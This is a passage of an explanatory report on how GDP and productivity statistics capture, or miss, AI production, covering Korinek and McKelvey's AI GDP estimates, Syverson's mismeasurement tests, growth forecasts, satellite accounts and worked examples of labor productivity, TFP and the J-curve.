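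Hulten and Nakamura call the underlying change "output-saving" technical change. Most innovation in economic models is resource-saving, meaning that producers need less labor and capital to make the same output. With output-saving innovation, consumers need less output to get the same benefit. In their model, the growth rate of living standards equals the growth rate of output per worker plus θ, the rate at which people get more out of each dollar of goods. If output per worker grows by 1 percent and θ is 2 percent, living standards rise by 3 percent, but GDP reflects only the 1 percent.

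Doing one's own taxes with AI fits this idea, although Hulten and Nakamura were mainly thinking of the internet's free information, which helps people choose better products. Their "expanded GDP" is GDP plus the amount people would be willing to pay for such gains. If each of the 4,000 households would have paid $1,000 for a return, expanded GDP in the example would be $10 million. The gain is smaller if doing the return takes up a weekend. Economists cannot observe θ, so they have to estimate it with methods like the chatbot survey, which have the same weaknesses here.

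Work has moved between markets and homes before. Byrne and colleagues mention that tax software reduced the use of paid preparers, and that by the mid-20th century households had taken over many tasks that paid domestic workers did early in the century. Byrne and colleagues would exclude such gains from productivity statistics, which are meant to describe what businesses produce. That choice is reasonable for measuring business productivity but less helpful for tracking a shift of production to AI, because the national accounts would show that accountants had lost work but not that AI was now doing it.

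SemiAnalysis uses the term "dark output" for AI work that is missing from official statistics or badly distorted in them. It includes work that people used to do for pay, and new work that nobody would have bought at the old price. For example, a literature review that cost $2,000 might now cost $2, so a company orders one before every project. Valuing them all at $2,000 would overstate their value, because the company would not have paid that much for each. Each is worth somewhere between $2 and $2,000 to the company, and nothing in the accounts would narrow the range.

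SemiAnalysis's headline figure of $1.5 trillion is an estimate of exposure, meaning the labor cost of tasks where companies' public statements about their own operations suggest that current AI could replace people or make them much more productive. The firm says the figure should not be read as missing output, and that most of its evidence so far points to AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

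One of its examples also overstates the problem. A company stops buying a $10,000 human resources service from another business and does the work itself with $10 of AI. SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. But the service was an intermediate input, like the furniture maker's accounting, so GDP stays the same unless the company passes the saving on to households through lower prices. SemiAnalysis would be right about current-dollar GDP if a household had been buying the service.

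### Output valued by what it costs

Government offices mostly give their services away, so statisticians have no market price to record. They instead add up what the services cost to provide, including pay, purchases and wear on buildings and equipment. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) quotes a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) note, according to which this method makes "an implicit assumption of negligible productivity change". For that reason, BLS leaves government out of its main productivity series, though GDP still includes it.

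Suppose a benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year. It pays clerks $5 million and buys $1 million of other inputs. It then replaces most of the clerks with an AI service that costs $1 million.

| $ million a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' pay | 5 | 1 |
| AI service | 0 | 1 |
| Other purchases | 1 | 1 |
| **Recorded output** | **6** | **3** |
| Claims handled | 100,000 | 100,000 |

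Recorded output falls by half, although the office handles as many claims as before. The change in real output depends on the deflator. If the deflator follows wages and the prices of other inputs, and these have not changed, real output also falls by half. If statisticians count claims instead, the cost per claim drops from $60 to $30, the deflator drops from 100 to 50, and real output remains at $6 million. Some countries measure the output of schools and hospitals more directly, but this is much harder for a police force or a foreign ministry.

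When the accounting firm kept its fees the same, the wages it stopped paying became profit. The benefits office has no fees or profit, so its $3 million saving disappears from the accounts unless the government spends the money on something else, or cuts taxes and households spend it. Leaving aside wear on equipment, the office's value added consists entirely of pay, so its labor share is 100 percent in both years, even though AI now does most of the work.

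Valuing output at cost can also overstate it. If the AI supplier charged $5 million, recorded output would rise to $7 million for the same 100,000 claims, so an expensive contract would look like an expansion of public services.

Software that companies write for their own use poses a similar problem. Suppose a company sells $100 million of goods a year, and its only cost is the $10 million it pays programmers to write an internal program. Statisticians record the program as a $10 million investment, so the company's output is $110 million and its operating surplus is $100 million. If the company instead produces an equally good program with $4 million of programmers' pay and a $1 million AI service, the recorded investment falls to $5 million and total output to $105 million. After subtracting the $5 million of costs, the operating surplus is still $100 million.

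The company has an extra $5 million in the bank, but the accounts show neither higher profit nor more software. GDP is $5 million lower because programmers earn $6 million less and the AI supplier earns $1 million more. Most of the lost wages are not recorded as capital income or any other income. A deflator based on programmers' wages would make real investment fall as well. Only an index that tracked the cost of a finished program could correct this.

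The 2025 SNA will apply the same rule to data. If the accounting firm used AI to organize its client records for a tenth of the $0.2 million it used to spend on staff, the recorded asset would shrink by 90 percent. Coyle and Poquiz raise the same objection for images, advertising and films that companies produce with AI at almost no cost. Using market prices instead would be hard, because it would require a standard unit for something like a song.

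### The earlier dispute over missing digital output

Economists have already tested whether errors of this kind could be large enough to mislead. American labor productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, but by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. Smartphones and social media spread during the slowdown, so some economists suspected that the faster growth had continued and the statistics had missed it.

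Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago calculated how much output would have to be missing from the statistics for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown. Without the slowdown, American GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or about $8,400 per person. He looked for signs of that output in four places.

If the statistics were missing digital output, the slowdown should have been worst in the countries where digital technology mattered most, but Syverson found no such relationship across about 30 countries. He also collected estimates of what the internet was worth to consumers. The largest covered about a third of the gap, even with generous assumptions about the value of people's time, and most covered a tenth or less. By 2018 the gap had grown to $4 trillion, and the largest estimate he knew of was about $900 billion, according to Marginal Revolution's *Syverson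 on Productivity* (2018).

The industries that make digital products also looked too small to account for the whole gap. Their real value added would have had to grow six times as much as recorded, and their output per hour would have had to rise by 363 percent in 11 years.

Finally, Syverson compared total income with total spending on output. Income had exceeded spending by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP since 2004, as one might expect if companies were paying people to make things they then gave away. But the gap first appeared in 1998, during the productivity boom, and it came from unusually high profits, while labor income had fallen. This test would be of little use for AI, because a machine can produce free output without anyone being paid to make it.

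Byrne and colleagues put the missing output at $3 trillion in 2009 dollars and tried to correct the statistics. They agreed that the errors were large but found that they had mattered more before 2004, and errors can explain a slowdown only if they grow. American production of computers and communications equipment, whose prices fell faster than official indexes showed, shrank from 2.9 percent of business value added in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2014. Better price indexes and a broader count of investment added 0.49 percentage points a year to estimated productivity growth from 1995 to 2004 but only 0.18 points from 2004 to 2014, which made the slowdown about 0.3 points larger.

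Free services made little difference to Byrne and colleagues' result. Counting advertising-funded media, such as newspapers and television, as household consumption would raise the level of GDP by about 0.5 percent and annual growth by less than 0.01 percentage points. A study that valued the time people spent online found much larger gains, averaging $25.2 billion of additional surplus each year from 2002 to 2011, equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of annual business growth. Byrne and colleagues left these gains out because they see time online as leisure, like playing soccer with one's children, where GDP includes the ball but not the enjoyment of the game.

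### Whether AI is different

Korinek and McKelvey accept these findings and do not claim that AI is distorting headline figures much today, but they argue that this could change. Better chips made workers more productive, and free websites were useful only to the extent that people spent time on them. Both kinds of gain depended on human labor or attention, which limited how large they could become. AI might replace the labor itself, which would remove that limit.

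Syverson's small estimates of consumer value may not be an upper limit for AI products that work unattended, because they describe products that people had to use themselves. A person can spend only so many hours a day on Facebook, but an AI agent that prepares a tax return may need almost none of its owner's time, and one household could have dozens of agents working at once.

But replacing labor does not in itself remove output from the statistics. When the accounting firm replaced its staff and kept its fees, current-dollar GDP included all of its output. Output goes missing only when the work moves into the home, when a price index misses a fall in price or a gain in quality, or when statisticians value the output at cost. Korinek and McKelvey explain why the missing amount could grow very large, but they do not estimate how much AI work will fall into these three cases.

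They calculate an upper bound on the error for the recent past. If all the quality gains they measure in AI had passed into final products, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The second figure is about twice the growth BEA recorded for the first half of 2025. The true error is probably far smaller, because an AI service that is twice as good does not give an accounting firm twice as many tax returns to prepare.

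Part of their argument implies that the error might shrink. Each AI model now competes mainly with earlier models, so the price of a given level of performance falls steeply and revenue grows much more slowly than output. Once AI competes with workers, its price may depend more on wages and stop falling so quickly. Revenue would then grow with use, and more of AI's output would enter GDP at close to what buyers think it is worth. This would apply to AI services that companies sell at a profit, but free and government services would remain a problem.

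By a rough calculation, at least $300 billion of additional output would have to go unrecorded each year to hide one percentage point of growth in an economy of more than $30 trillion. The GDP-B estimate for chatbots rose by $67 billion in its latest year, and some of that may already be in GDP. If all of the $1.5 trillion of work in SemiAnalysis' estimate disappeared from the accounts over five years, it would hide about one percentage point of growth a year, two-thirds of the slowdown that Syverson studied. But much of that work is done for businesses and would still be counted through the products they sell.

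Korinek and McKelvey are right that AI could cause much larger errors than earlier digital products, but there is no evidence yet that it has. The risk is greatest where statisticians have no independent measure of output, as in government offices and companies' internal software projects. Payroll records there would show the full loss of human work, but statisticians would value the AI work that replaced it only at cost. In GDP, a heavily automated government could therefore look like one that had cut its services.

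## Separate estimates of AI production and their gap with GDP growth

National accounts don't list AI separately and often value its work poorly. Economists can instead estimate AI production from the computers that carry it out, as Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada have done for the United States. They estimate that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew more than twentyfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the American economy grew by a few percent a year. Both figures can be right, because the price of AI has fallen almost as fast as its output has risen.

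### From electricity to AI output

Korinek and McKelvey start with data centers' electricity use because AI companies disclose little about how much computing they do. A chip of a given type draws a known amount of power, so a data center's electricity use indicates how long its chips have run. The electricity figures are projections that SemiAnalysis made in 2024, and the data on which chips the data centers contain come from Epoch AI, a research group.

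Suppose a data center uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours in a day, and each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws one kilowatt. The chips have then run for a total of 10,000 hours, and if this type of chip rents for $2 an hour, the day's computing is worth $20,000. Korinek and McKelvey make this kind of calculation for the whole country, using the lowest contract rate they can find for each type of chip. Their estimate includes chips that a company owns and uses itself. It also includes the computing used to answer free users' questions, which GDP leaves out.

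| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI computing ($ billion) | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 |
| Amount of computing (millions of H100 equivalents) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 |

An H100 is a common AI chip made by Nvidia. The amount of computing tripled each year, while its value rose about 2.4-fold a year, because newer chips provide more computing per dollar. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales. It shows spending growing faster, by 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025, but they consider the two estimates consistent after allowing for their different coverage.

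Korinek and McKelvey then divide the computing between developing new models and running existing ones for users (inference). Hardly any data exist on this split, so they rely on anecdotal accounts and assume it is even.

They then build a price index for what the models produce, using prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to many companies' models. Each month, they find the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests and compare its price with that of the cheapest model at the same level a month earlier. The price per token, which is roughly a word fragment, fell by about 97 percent a year. But newer models give longer answers, with length growing about 2.2-fold a year. After adjusting for this, the price fell by about 94 percent a year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much AI output as a year earlier.

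For the other half of the computing, the price index follows research on training efficiency, which finds that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two-thirds a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites a separate and nearly identical estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year.

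In 2024, spending on inference rose 2.45-fold and each dollar bought 16 times as much, so the volume of inference rose about 39-fold. Training output rose nearly ninefold, because AI companies used about three times as much computing and used it nearly three times as efficiently. The average of the two is a 24-fold increase, which Korinek and McKelvey report as growth of 2,290 percent. Their figure for 2025 is almost identical.

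### AI as an island economy

To measure AI production in a way comparable with GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that every data center and AI lab is on an island with no human inhabitants. The island imports electricity and human labor, exports AI services to the human economy, and invests by training new models. They define AI GDP as the island's exports plus its investment, minus its imports. Chips and buildings cancel out because they are added as investment and subtracted as imports.

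| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training new models | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Minus human labor | 1.9 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| **AI GDP** | **41.9** | **102.5** | **250.7** |

Korinek and McKelvey do not observe the revenue from AI services, so they assume that companies charge 1.5 times the cost of the computing. They also set the labor needed to build and run the services at 10 percent of that cost, which they call a first-pass figure.

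AI GDP was $251 billion in 2025, which is less than 1 percent of GDP and similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. It is mostly a regrouping of activity that ordinary GDP already includes, so adding the two would count most of it twice. Like ordinary GDP, it does not subtract the wear on equipment. Data centers have to replace their chips often, so a figure that allowed for this would be considerably lower.

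AI GDP measures the cost of computing, which can be very different from the amount of human work it replaces. The accounting firm in the earlier example cut its payroll by $5 million and paid an AI supplier $1 million. The supplier paid $0.1 million in wages and bought nothing else, so its contribution to AI GDP is $0.9 million. If the firm kept its fees the same, its owners gained $4 million, which all counts as part of the human economy. If the price of the AI service then fell by half, AI GDP would shrink, even though AI still did as much of the firm's work.

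### Why real AI GDP reaches $31 trillion

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate AI GDP at constant 2023 prices. By this measure, it grew by about 2,600 percent a year, from $42 billion in 2023 to $1.1 trillion in 2024 and $31.2 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about the size of the American economy.

The figure is an estimate of what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices. It does not mean that AI now produces as much as everyone in the United States, because hardly anyone would have bought that much AI output at those prices. If the accounting firm bought its $1 million AI service in 2025, the same service would have cost about $256 million two years earlier, because the price index fell to a sixteenth of its level twice. At that price, a firm with $10 million of sales would have kept its staff.

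American statisticians limit this problem by comparing only neighboring years and averaging the results at old and new prices. Suppose people in a small economy spend $1,000 in one year. They buy 5 units of an AI product, which make up 0.5 percent of spending, and 995 units of everything else, all at $1 each. The next year, the AI product's price falls to 10 cents, so they buy 100 units of it. Nothing else changes.

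| | First year's purchases | Second year's purchases | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first year's prices | 5 + 995 = $1,000 | 100 + 995 = $1,095 | 9.5% |
| At the second year's prices | 0.50 + 995 = $995.50 | 10 + 995 = $1,005 | about 1% |
| Fisher average | | | about 5.1% |

Calculating growth at the old prices exaggerates it, because the extra 95 units are valued at $1 each even though people bought them only once they were cheap. Using the new prices understates growth, because even the first 5 units are valued at 10 cents, although people had been willing to pay $1. The Fisher index takes the square root of the product of the two growth factors, √(1.095 × 1.0095) ≈ 1.051, which means growth of about 5.1 percent. Spending rose by only 0.5 percent.

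Korinek and McKelvey also use a Fisher index, linking each year to the next, but the problem returns when they convert the result into 2023 dollars by multiplying the 2023 value by two enormous growth factors. The product has little relation to AI's share of the economy, for which the $251 billion figure is a better guide.

Growth of 5.1 percent is still very high for an economy in which only one small product changed. This growth would appear directly in GDP only if the product went to final buyers such as households. If businesses bought all of the product as an intermediate input, the growth would add nothing directly, just as real GDP did not change when the accounting firm's AI service became twice as good. Real GDP would increase only if those businesses then made more or better final products.

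This is why Korinek and McKelvey treat their estimate of AI's possible effect on American growth, 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025, as an upper bound. They say economists do not understand well how better AI translates into final products.

### Why fast growth in AI can leave GDP growth ordinary

So far, the AI boom has changed the level of American GDP very little. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to simulate the economy without the boom in data centers. He estimated that building them had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The simulation covers only extra spending. Furman thinks AI is also starting to raise productivity, but that the effect is still small and debatable.

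A sector's effect on GDP growth depends on its share of spending as well as its own growth rate. Suppose 10 percent of spending goes to products whose output grows by 50 percent a year, and 90 percent goes to housing, hospital care and other things whose output grows by 1 percent. The economy then grows by about 5.9 percent. If the fast-growing products become so cheap that their share of spending drops to 5 percent, the economy grows by only about 3.5 percent, although every sector is growing as fast as before.

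Computer chips followed a similar pattern for decades. Their quality-adjusted output grew enormously, but the price of a given level of performance fell so fast that the industry's share of GDP stayed modest. AI's share has been rising because its dollar value more than doubled each year, but it would have risen far more if prices hadn't fallen.

Slow sectors also limit how much cheaper AI can make other things. Once competition had pushed the accounting firm's fees down to $6 million, the firm spent $2 million on its remaining staff, $1 million on old inputs and $1 million on the AI service, and kept $2 million as profit. If the AI service became free, fees could fall to $5 million, and the price of a tax return would drop from $600 to $500. Further improvements in AI would lower the price only if AI could also replace the remaining staff or reduce the other costs.

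The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas make this kind of argument about the whole economy in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively, but consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, while stressing that it is not a forecast. That would still be a big change from the current rate of about 2 percent, because an economy growing by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. Growing tenfold in the same period would require 16.6 percent a year.

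Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires several things at once. AI would have to automate the whole economy quickly. People would have to keep spending heavily on the automated products rather than switch to things that depend on personal contact or scarce materials. Businesses would have to invest in producing the extra output, and somebody would have to buy it. Cyberattacks using AI would have to leave most of the gain intact, and AI would have to automate research so thoroughly that technology improved explosively.

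Moll and Imas have bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They accept that GDP may not capture all of AI's benefits, so some of the growth they doubt could happen without appearing in the official figures.

### The case for much faster growth

Many people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for the economy to double during the 2030s, perhaps more than once. Moll and Imas suspect that these forecasters are extrapolating from their own surroundings, and they point out that Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

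But they agree that nothing in growth theory rules it out. In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains because there are too few people to use the machines. This limit disappears if machines can also do the workers' jobs. Suppose every $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year, owners spend half of that output on new machines, and $10 of machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by $15, or 15 percent, in the first year, and both the stock and output keep growing by 15 percent a year.

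In this example, technology does not improve at all, so Moll and Imas's condition about automated research may be stronger than necessary. The example does require machines that can do essentially every kind of work, including making more machines.

Some current figures also support the case for fast growth. At the rents Carpinelli and colleagues estimate, a rack of AI chips earns back its full installation cost in less than a year. If AI GDP in current dollars kept growing by 145 percent a year, it would pass the present size of the American economy in under six years. AI is also doing research, and Carollo and colleagues' examples include OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

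The high rents partly reflect a chip shortage, though, and would probably fall as companies installed more chips. Extrapolating a growth rate of 145 percent is also risky because AI companies need power stations and chip factories that take years to build. Carollo and colleagues find that most businesses still use AI lightly or not at all. Moll and Imas have the better argument for the next few years, because AI is far from automating the whole economy. Their argument is weaker for the mid-2030s, because many of the jobs that now hold growth back might be automated by then.

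A change of this kind might appear in the statistics suddenly. Korinek and McKelvey think AI prices might stop falling so fast once AI competes mainly with workers. If that happened, growth in AI output would start to raise GDP instead of being offset by falling prices. A central bank accustomed to slow growth and low inflation could be unprepared.

### How much the estimates depend on their assumptions

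Korinek and McKelvey's method depends on several numbers that nobody outside the AI companies knows. Changing them one at a time shows which affect its estimates most.

| Assumption | AI GDP in 2025 ($ billion) | Increase in volume of AI production, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 251 | 24-fold |
| 70% of computing goes to training | 233 | 18-fold |
| 70% of computing goes to inference | 268 | 30-fold |
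| AI services sell at the cost of computing | 196 | 24-fold |
| AI services sell at twice the cost of computing | 306 | 24-fold |
| Price of inference falls 30% a year, not 94% | 251 | 6-fold |

*Calculated from Korinek and McKelvey's figures.*

The dollar estimate stays between about $200 billion and $300 billion in every row, but the growth in volume depends heavily on the price index. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, which official statisticians would already regard as unusually fast, AI production would have grown about sixfold in 2024, a quarter of the original estimate.

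The price index measures quality by test scores, but a model that scores higher is not necessarily more useful. Korinek and McKelvey note that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. The economics blog Conversable Economist adds that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond a certain point. If an older model already fills in tax forms correctly, an accounting firm gains little from one that can also solve research problems in mathematics.

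The prices may also be unrepresentative. The index follows the cheapest model at each level of performance, which may be a free-to-copy "open" model that few customers choose. Carollo and colleagues cite data suggesting that fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who use AI use open models, and that the share among businesses is similarly low. OpenRouter's customers also tend to be unusually sophisticated. Software prices overall have been rising, and Carollo and colleagues suggest that new AI features may be partly why. If so, the prices many businesses pay for AI inside their software could be changing very differently from the index.

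Profit margins create another problem, because Korinek and McKelvey estimate spending from the cost of computing but adjust it with the price that customers pay. Suppose $1 of computing produces 100 answers, which a company sells for $2. The next year it sells the same 100 answers for $1. Estimated spending stays at $1 but the price index falls by half, so the calculation shows output doubling when it has not changed. The method therefore works only if margins are fairly stable. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that margins on inference are positive but modest, which they consider consistent with stable margins.

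Better information on margins is hard to get because, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, Google and Meta do not publish separate profits for their AI research units, and the big cloud companies do not separate AI from their ordinary business. The assumed margin also yields an estimate of $164 billion of AI services in 2025, well above Morningstar's estimate of roughly $100 billion in actual revenue. Free use and companies' use of their own models could explain much of the difference, since neither brings in revenue.

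Korinek and McKelvey's dollar figures are based on the assumption that each type of chip rents for the same price throughout the period. In a Federal Reserve note, Soto and colleagues (2026) describe advanced memory as a growing bottleneck for AI. If shortages push up chip rents, the dollar figures would understate the value of AI computing.

The assumed even split between training and inference has little effect on the total, but it matters for estimating how much AI production serves customers. If the split is right, half of the computing goes into making better AI, and only the other half produces anything customers can use today. AI production could therefore rise entirely because of AI companies' own research, without AI taking over any more work in the rest of the economy.

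### What an official AI account would need

Statistical agencies could replace many of these assumptions with data by creating a satellite account, an official supplementary table that regroups economic activity without changing headline GDP. BEA already has one for the marine economy, which made up 1.8 percent of GDP in 2022, and one for the digital economy, which made up 10 percent.

An agency building such an account starts from its supply and use tables, which record what each industry makes and who buys it. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes how statisticians choose the relevant product categories, estimate how much of each belongs in the account, and then use the tables to work out the value added, employment and pay involved.

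The choice of categories depends on how the agency defines AI. Chips, software, computing services and research are obvious candidates, but Highfill and colleagues leave open whether data center construction should count. Estimating AI's share of each category is harder, because the American tables have no category that contains only AI products, although they are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking.

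Statisticians would therefore need outside data, such as company filings or purchased market research. Government surveys could help if agencies asked the questions regularly. A 2019 survey found 2,590 American companies that spent money on AI research, but the agency that ran it has not asked about this consistently since. In their earlier working paper, Highfill and colleagues say that BEA usually needs money from Congress or another agency to develop a new account, which often takes years.

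They also suggest using the number of data scientists and similar specialists to estimate how much AI software an industry produces. This could work while AI development depends on large human teams, but it would become misleading if AI systems took over much of the programming, because production could then rise while the number of specialists fell. Electricity or computing would be a better basis, which is a strong argument for Korinek and McKelvey's approach.

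In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a shorter paper for policymakers, Korinek and McKelvey urge agencies to start work on AI accounts now. Governments took decades to begin treating research as investment in GDP, and AI may change the economy much faster. A finance ministry also needs to know the size of the AI sector to estimate what a tax on AI would raise or to plan for a loss of income tax from workers.

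Two statistical agencies have begun work on separate estimates of AI production. In June 2026, BEA's director, Vipin Arora, promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year. They are to cover activities including data center construction, algorithm development and energy use (Arora 2026). BEA does not appear to have released any figures by early December. In Britain, ONS announced in September that it would develop an AI account, and it has identified the products it considers relevant. An ONS article on data centers describes the account as a possible way to track AI investment, production and use.

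Keeping such an account going may be as hard as starting it. BEA's *Digital Economy* account is the closest American precedent, and its latest estimates date from December 2023.

An account limited to AI production would also leave out much of what matters for people's economic importance. It could show that the accounting firm's supplier had sold $1 million of AI services, but it would not connect that sale to the $5 million in wages the firm stopped paying. *Counting AI*, published by the Brookings Institution, proposes accounts that would also cover workers' moves between jobs and how households use their time. These could help show what happened to the former accountants and whether clients were now doing their own taxes with a chatbot. The paper also proposes an index of AI use by industry and region, which agencies could produce sooner. It would combine surveys with usage data from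 AI companies.

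## What productivity figures show when AI replaces hours of work

Economists usually look for the effects of a new technology in productivity statistics, which compare what an economy produces with what it uses to produce it. American productivity grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, and some economists credit AI for the gains of the past two years. Such gains could mean that AI helps people get more done, or that AI now does work people used to do. The two main measures, labor productivity and total factor productivity, don't separate these cases well.

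### Dividing AI's output by human hours

Labor productivity is real output divided by hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) counts the hours of employees, business owners and unpaid family workers. It does not count the running time of an AI system, but output includes whatever the system produces for sale. Every tax return that an AI system prepares therefore raises measured labor productivity, even if no person worked on it.

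Suppose everyone at the accounting firm and its AI supplier earns $50 an hour. The firm's original payroll of $7 million paid for 140,000 hours of work, and each hour produced $64 of value added. After the firm cut its payroll to $2 million and kept its fees the same, its staff worked 40,000 hours. The AI supplier's payroll of $0.1 million paid for another 2,000. Together they still produced $9 million of value added, but in 42,000 hours, so value added per hour rose to $214.

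The effect on the wider economy depends on the former staff, who used to work the other 98,000 hours.

| Case | Hours worked | Value added | Value added per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 140,000 | $9.00 million | $64 |
| Former staff find jobs producing $20 an hour | 140,000 | $10.96 million | $78 |
| Former staff stop working | 42,000 | $9.00 million | $214 |
| Firm keeps all its staff, and AI makes them 22% more effective | 140,000 | $10.96 million | $78 |

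If the former staff take jobs in which they produce $20 an hour, average productivity over all 140,000 hours rises 22 percent, to $78 an hour. The totals would be the same if the firm had kept everyone and AI had helped each of them serve more clients, so they don't show whether most of the accountants moved to much less productive work or all of them became better at their old jobs.

If the former staff stop working altogether, the economy produces $1.96 million less than if they had taken the $20 jobs. Measured productivity is still much higher, at $214 an hour, because the average leaves out their low-output hours.

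Reading output and hours separately helps with this last case. A 70 percent fall in hours would be obvious if it happened across a whole country, but total hours do not fall when displaced workers find other jobs. Industry figures would show hours moving out of accounting, but that alone would not identify AI as the cause, because hours also moved out of farming and manufacturing long before AI.

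Output per hour is an average, so it doesn't measure workers' importance, which depends on how much output would be lost without them. Suppose AI prepares every tax return at a firm and the remaining staff mostly chat with clients. If they stayed home, the firm might lose very little. If the law required a human accountant to sign each return, the firm would have nothing to sell without its staff, but value added per hour would still be $214.

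Output per hour worked stops being meaningful as human work approaches zero. A company with no staff adds to the country's output but not to its hours worked, and the company's own productivity is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

Errors in price indexes also distort measured productivity. If competition cut the firm's fees to $6 million but the price index fell only to 80 when it should have fallen to 60, measured value added per hour would be about $155 instead of $214.

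### Total factor productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to take account of machines as well as people. The standard growth-accounting formula, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, set it out, is

g_Y = s_K × g_K + s_L × g_L + g_A

Here g_Y is the growth of output, g_K the growth of capital and g_L the growth of hours worked. The weights s_K and s_L are the shares of income that go to capital and labor, and g_A is TFP growth. Economists have no direct measure of g_A, so they calculate it by subtracting the contributions of capital and labor from output growth. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours by 0.5 percent, and capital receives 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent. Capital then accounts for 1.6 percentage points of growth and labor for 0.3, which leaves 1.1 for TFP.

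Because the two shares add up to one, subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives a formula for labor productivity:

g_Y − g_L = s_K × (g_K − g_L) + g_A

Labor productivity, or output per hour, can grow because there is more capital for each hour of work, which economists call capital deepening, or because TFP grows. In the example, labor productivity grows by 2.5 percent, with capital deepening contributing 1.4 points and TFP 1.1.

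AI could replace a lot of human work without raising TFP. With the same income shares, suppose businesses cut hours by 2 percent and install 3 percent more capital to do the work. The lost hours subtract 1.2 percentage points from growth and the new capital adds 1.2, so output stays the same and TFP growth is zero, but output per hour rises by about 2 percent.

TFP rises when the replacement is cheap. At the old rates of pay and profit, the accounting firm used $9 million of labor and capital to produce $9 million of value added. After the change, the two companies use $2.1 million of labor, the firm's original $2 million of capital and at most $0.9 million of the AI supplier's capital. The same output now takes about $5 million of inputs, a TFP gain of roughly 80 percent. TFP therefore reflects how much AI saves, not how much human work it has taken over.

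A rise in TFP does not identify its cause either. Because TFP is a remainder, it includes the effects of better management, busier factories, more experienced workers and any error in measuring output or capital. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors repeat an old description of it as a "measure of our ignorance". AI can add another error. If price indexes miss improvements in AI chips, recorded capital grows too slowly, and some of the chips' contribution is counted as TFP.

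### The productivity J-curve

Syverson had earlier found that the uncounted value of free digital services was too small to explain America's productivity slowdown after 2004. The J-curve paper examines a different omission, the investment that companies make but statisticians do not record. A company adopting a major new technology has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and often change what it sells. This takes time away from ordinary production, so measured productivity at first falls or grows too slowly. Later the new procedures raise output, and measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity because the earlier investment was never recorded as capital. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, like the letter J.

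Suppose the accounting firm gets ready for AI before it lays anyone off. For a year, its staff spend 14,000 of their 140,000 hours designing new procedures and learning to check the AI's work. They prepare 9,000 tax returns instead of 10,000, so value added falls from $9 million to $8 million, or from $64 to $57 an hour. The following year they all go back to client work and prepare 11,000 returns, so value added rises to $10 million, or $71 an hour.

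Measured productivity fell by 11 percent in the first year and rose by 25 percent in the second. If statisticians had counted the new procedures as a $1 million investment, they would have recorded no change in the first year and a rise of 11 percent in the second. Part of that rise would count as a return on the investment rather than as total factor productivity (TFP).

For a single type of investment, the J-curve formula for the error can be written as

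true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = m × i × (g_I − g_K)

where m is the unrecorded investment that accompanies each recorded dollar, i is recorded investment as a share of output, g_I is the growth of investment and g_K the growth of the capital stock. Suppose every dollar spent on AI equipment requires $2 of unrecorded work, and AI equipment makes up 2 percent of output. In the boom, investment grows by 50 percent a year and the stock by 30 percent. Official figures then understate TFP growth by 2 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.8 percentage points. Later, investment grows by 5 percent and the stock by 15 percent, and official figures overstate TFP growth by 0.4 points. Once the two grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if companies are still making unrecorded investments.

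Estimating m is the hard part. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors infer it from share prices, on the theory that investors also pay for assets missing from a company's books. Among American listed companies since 1961, each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with roughly $1.90 to $3 of market value, compared with about $1 for each dollar of assets on the balance sheet.

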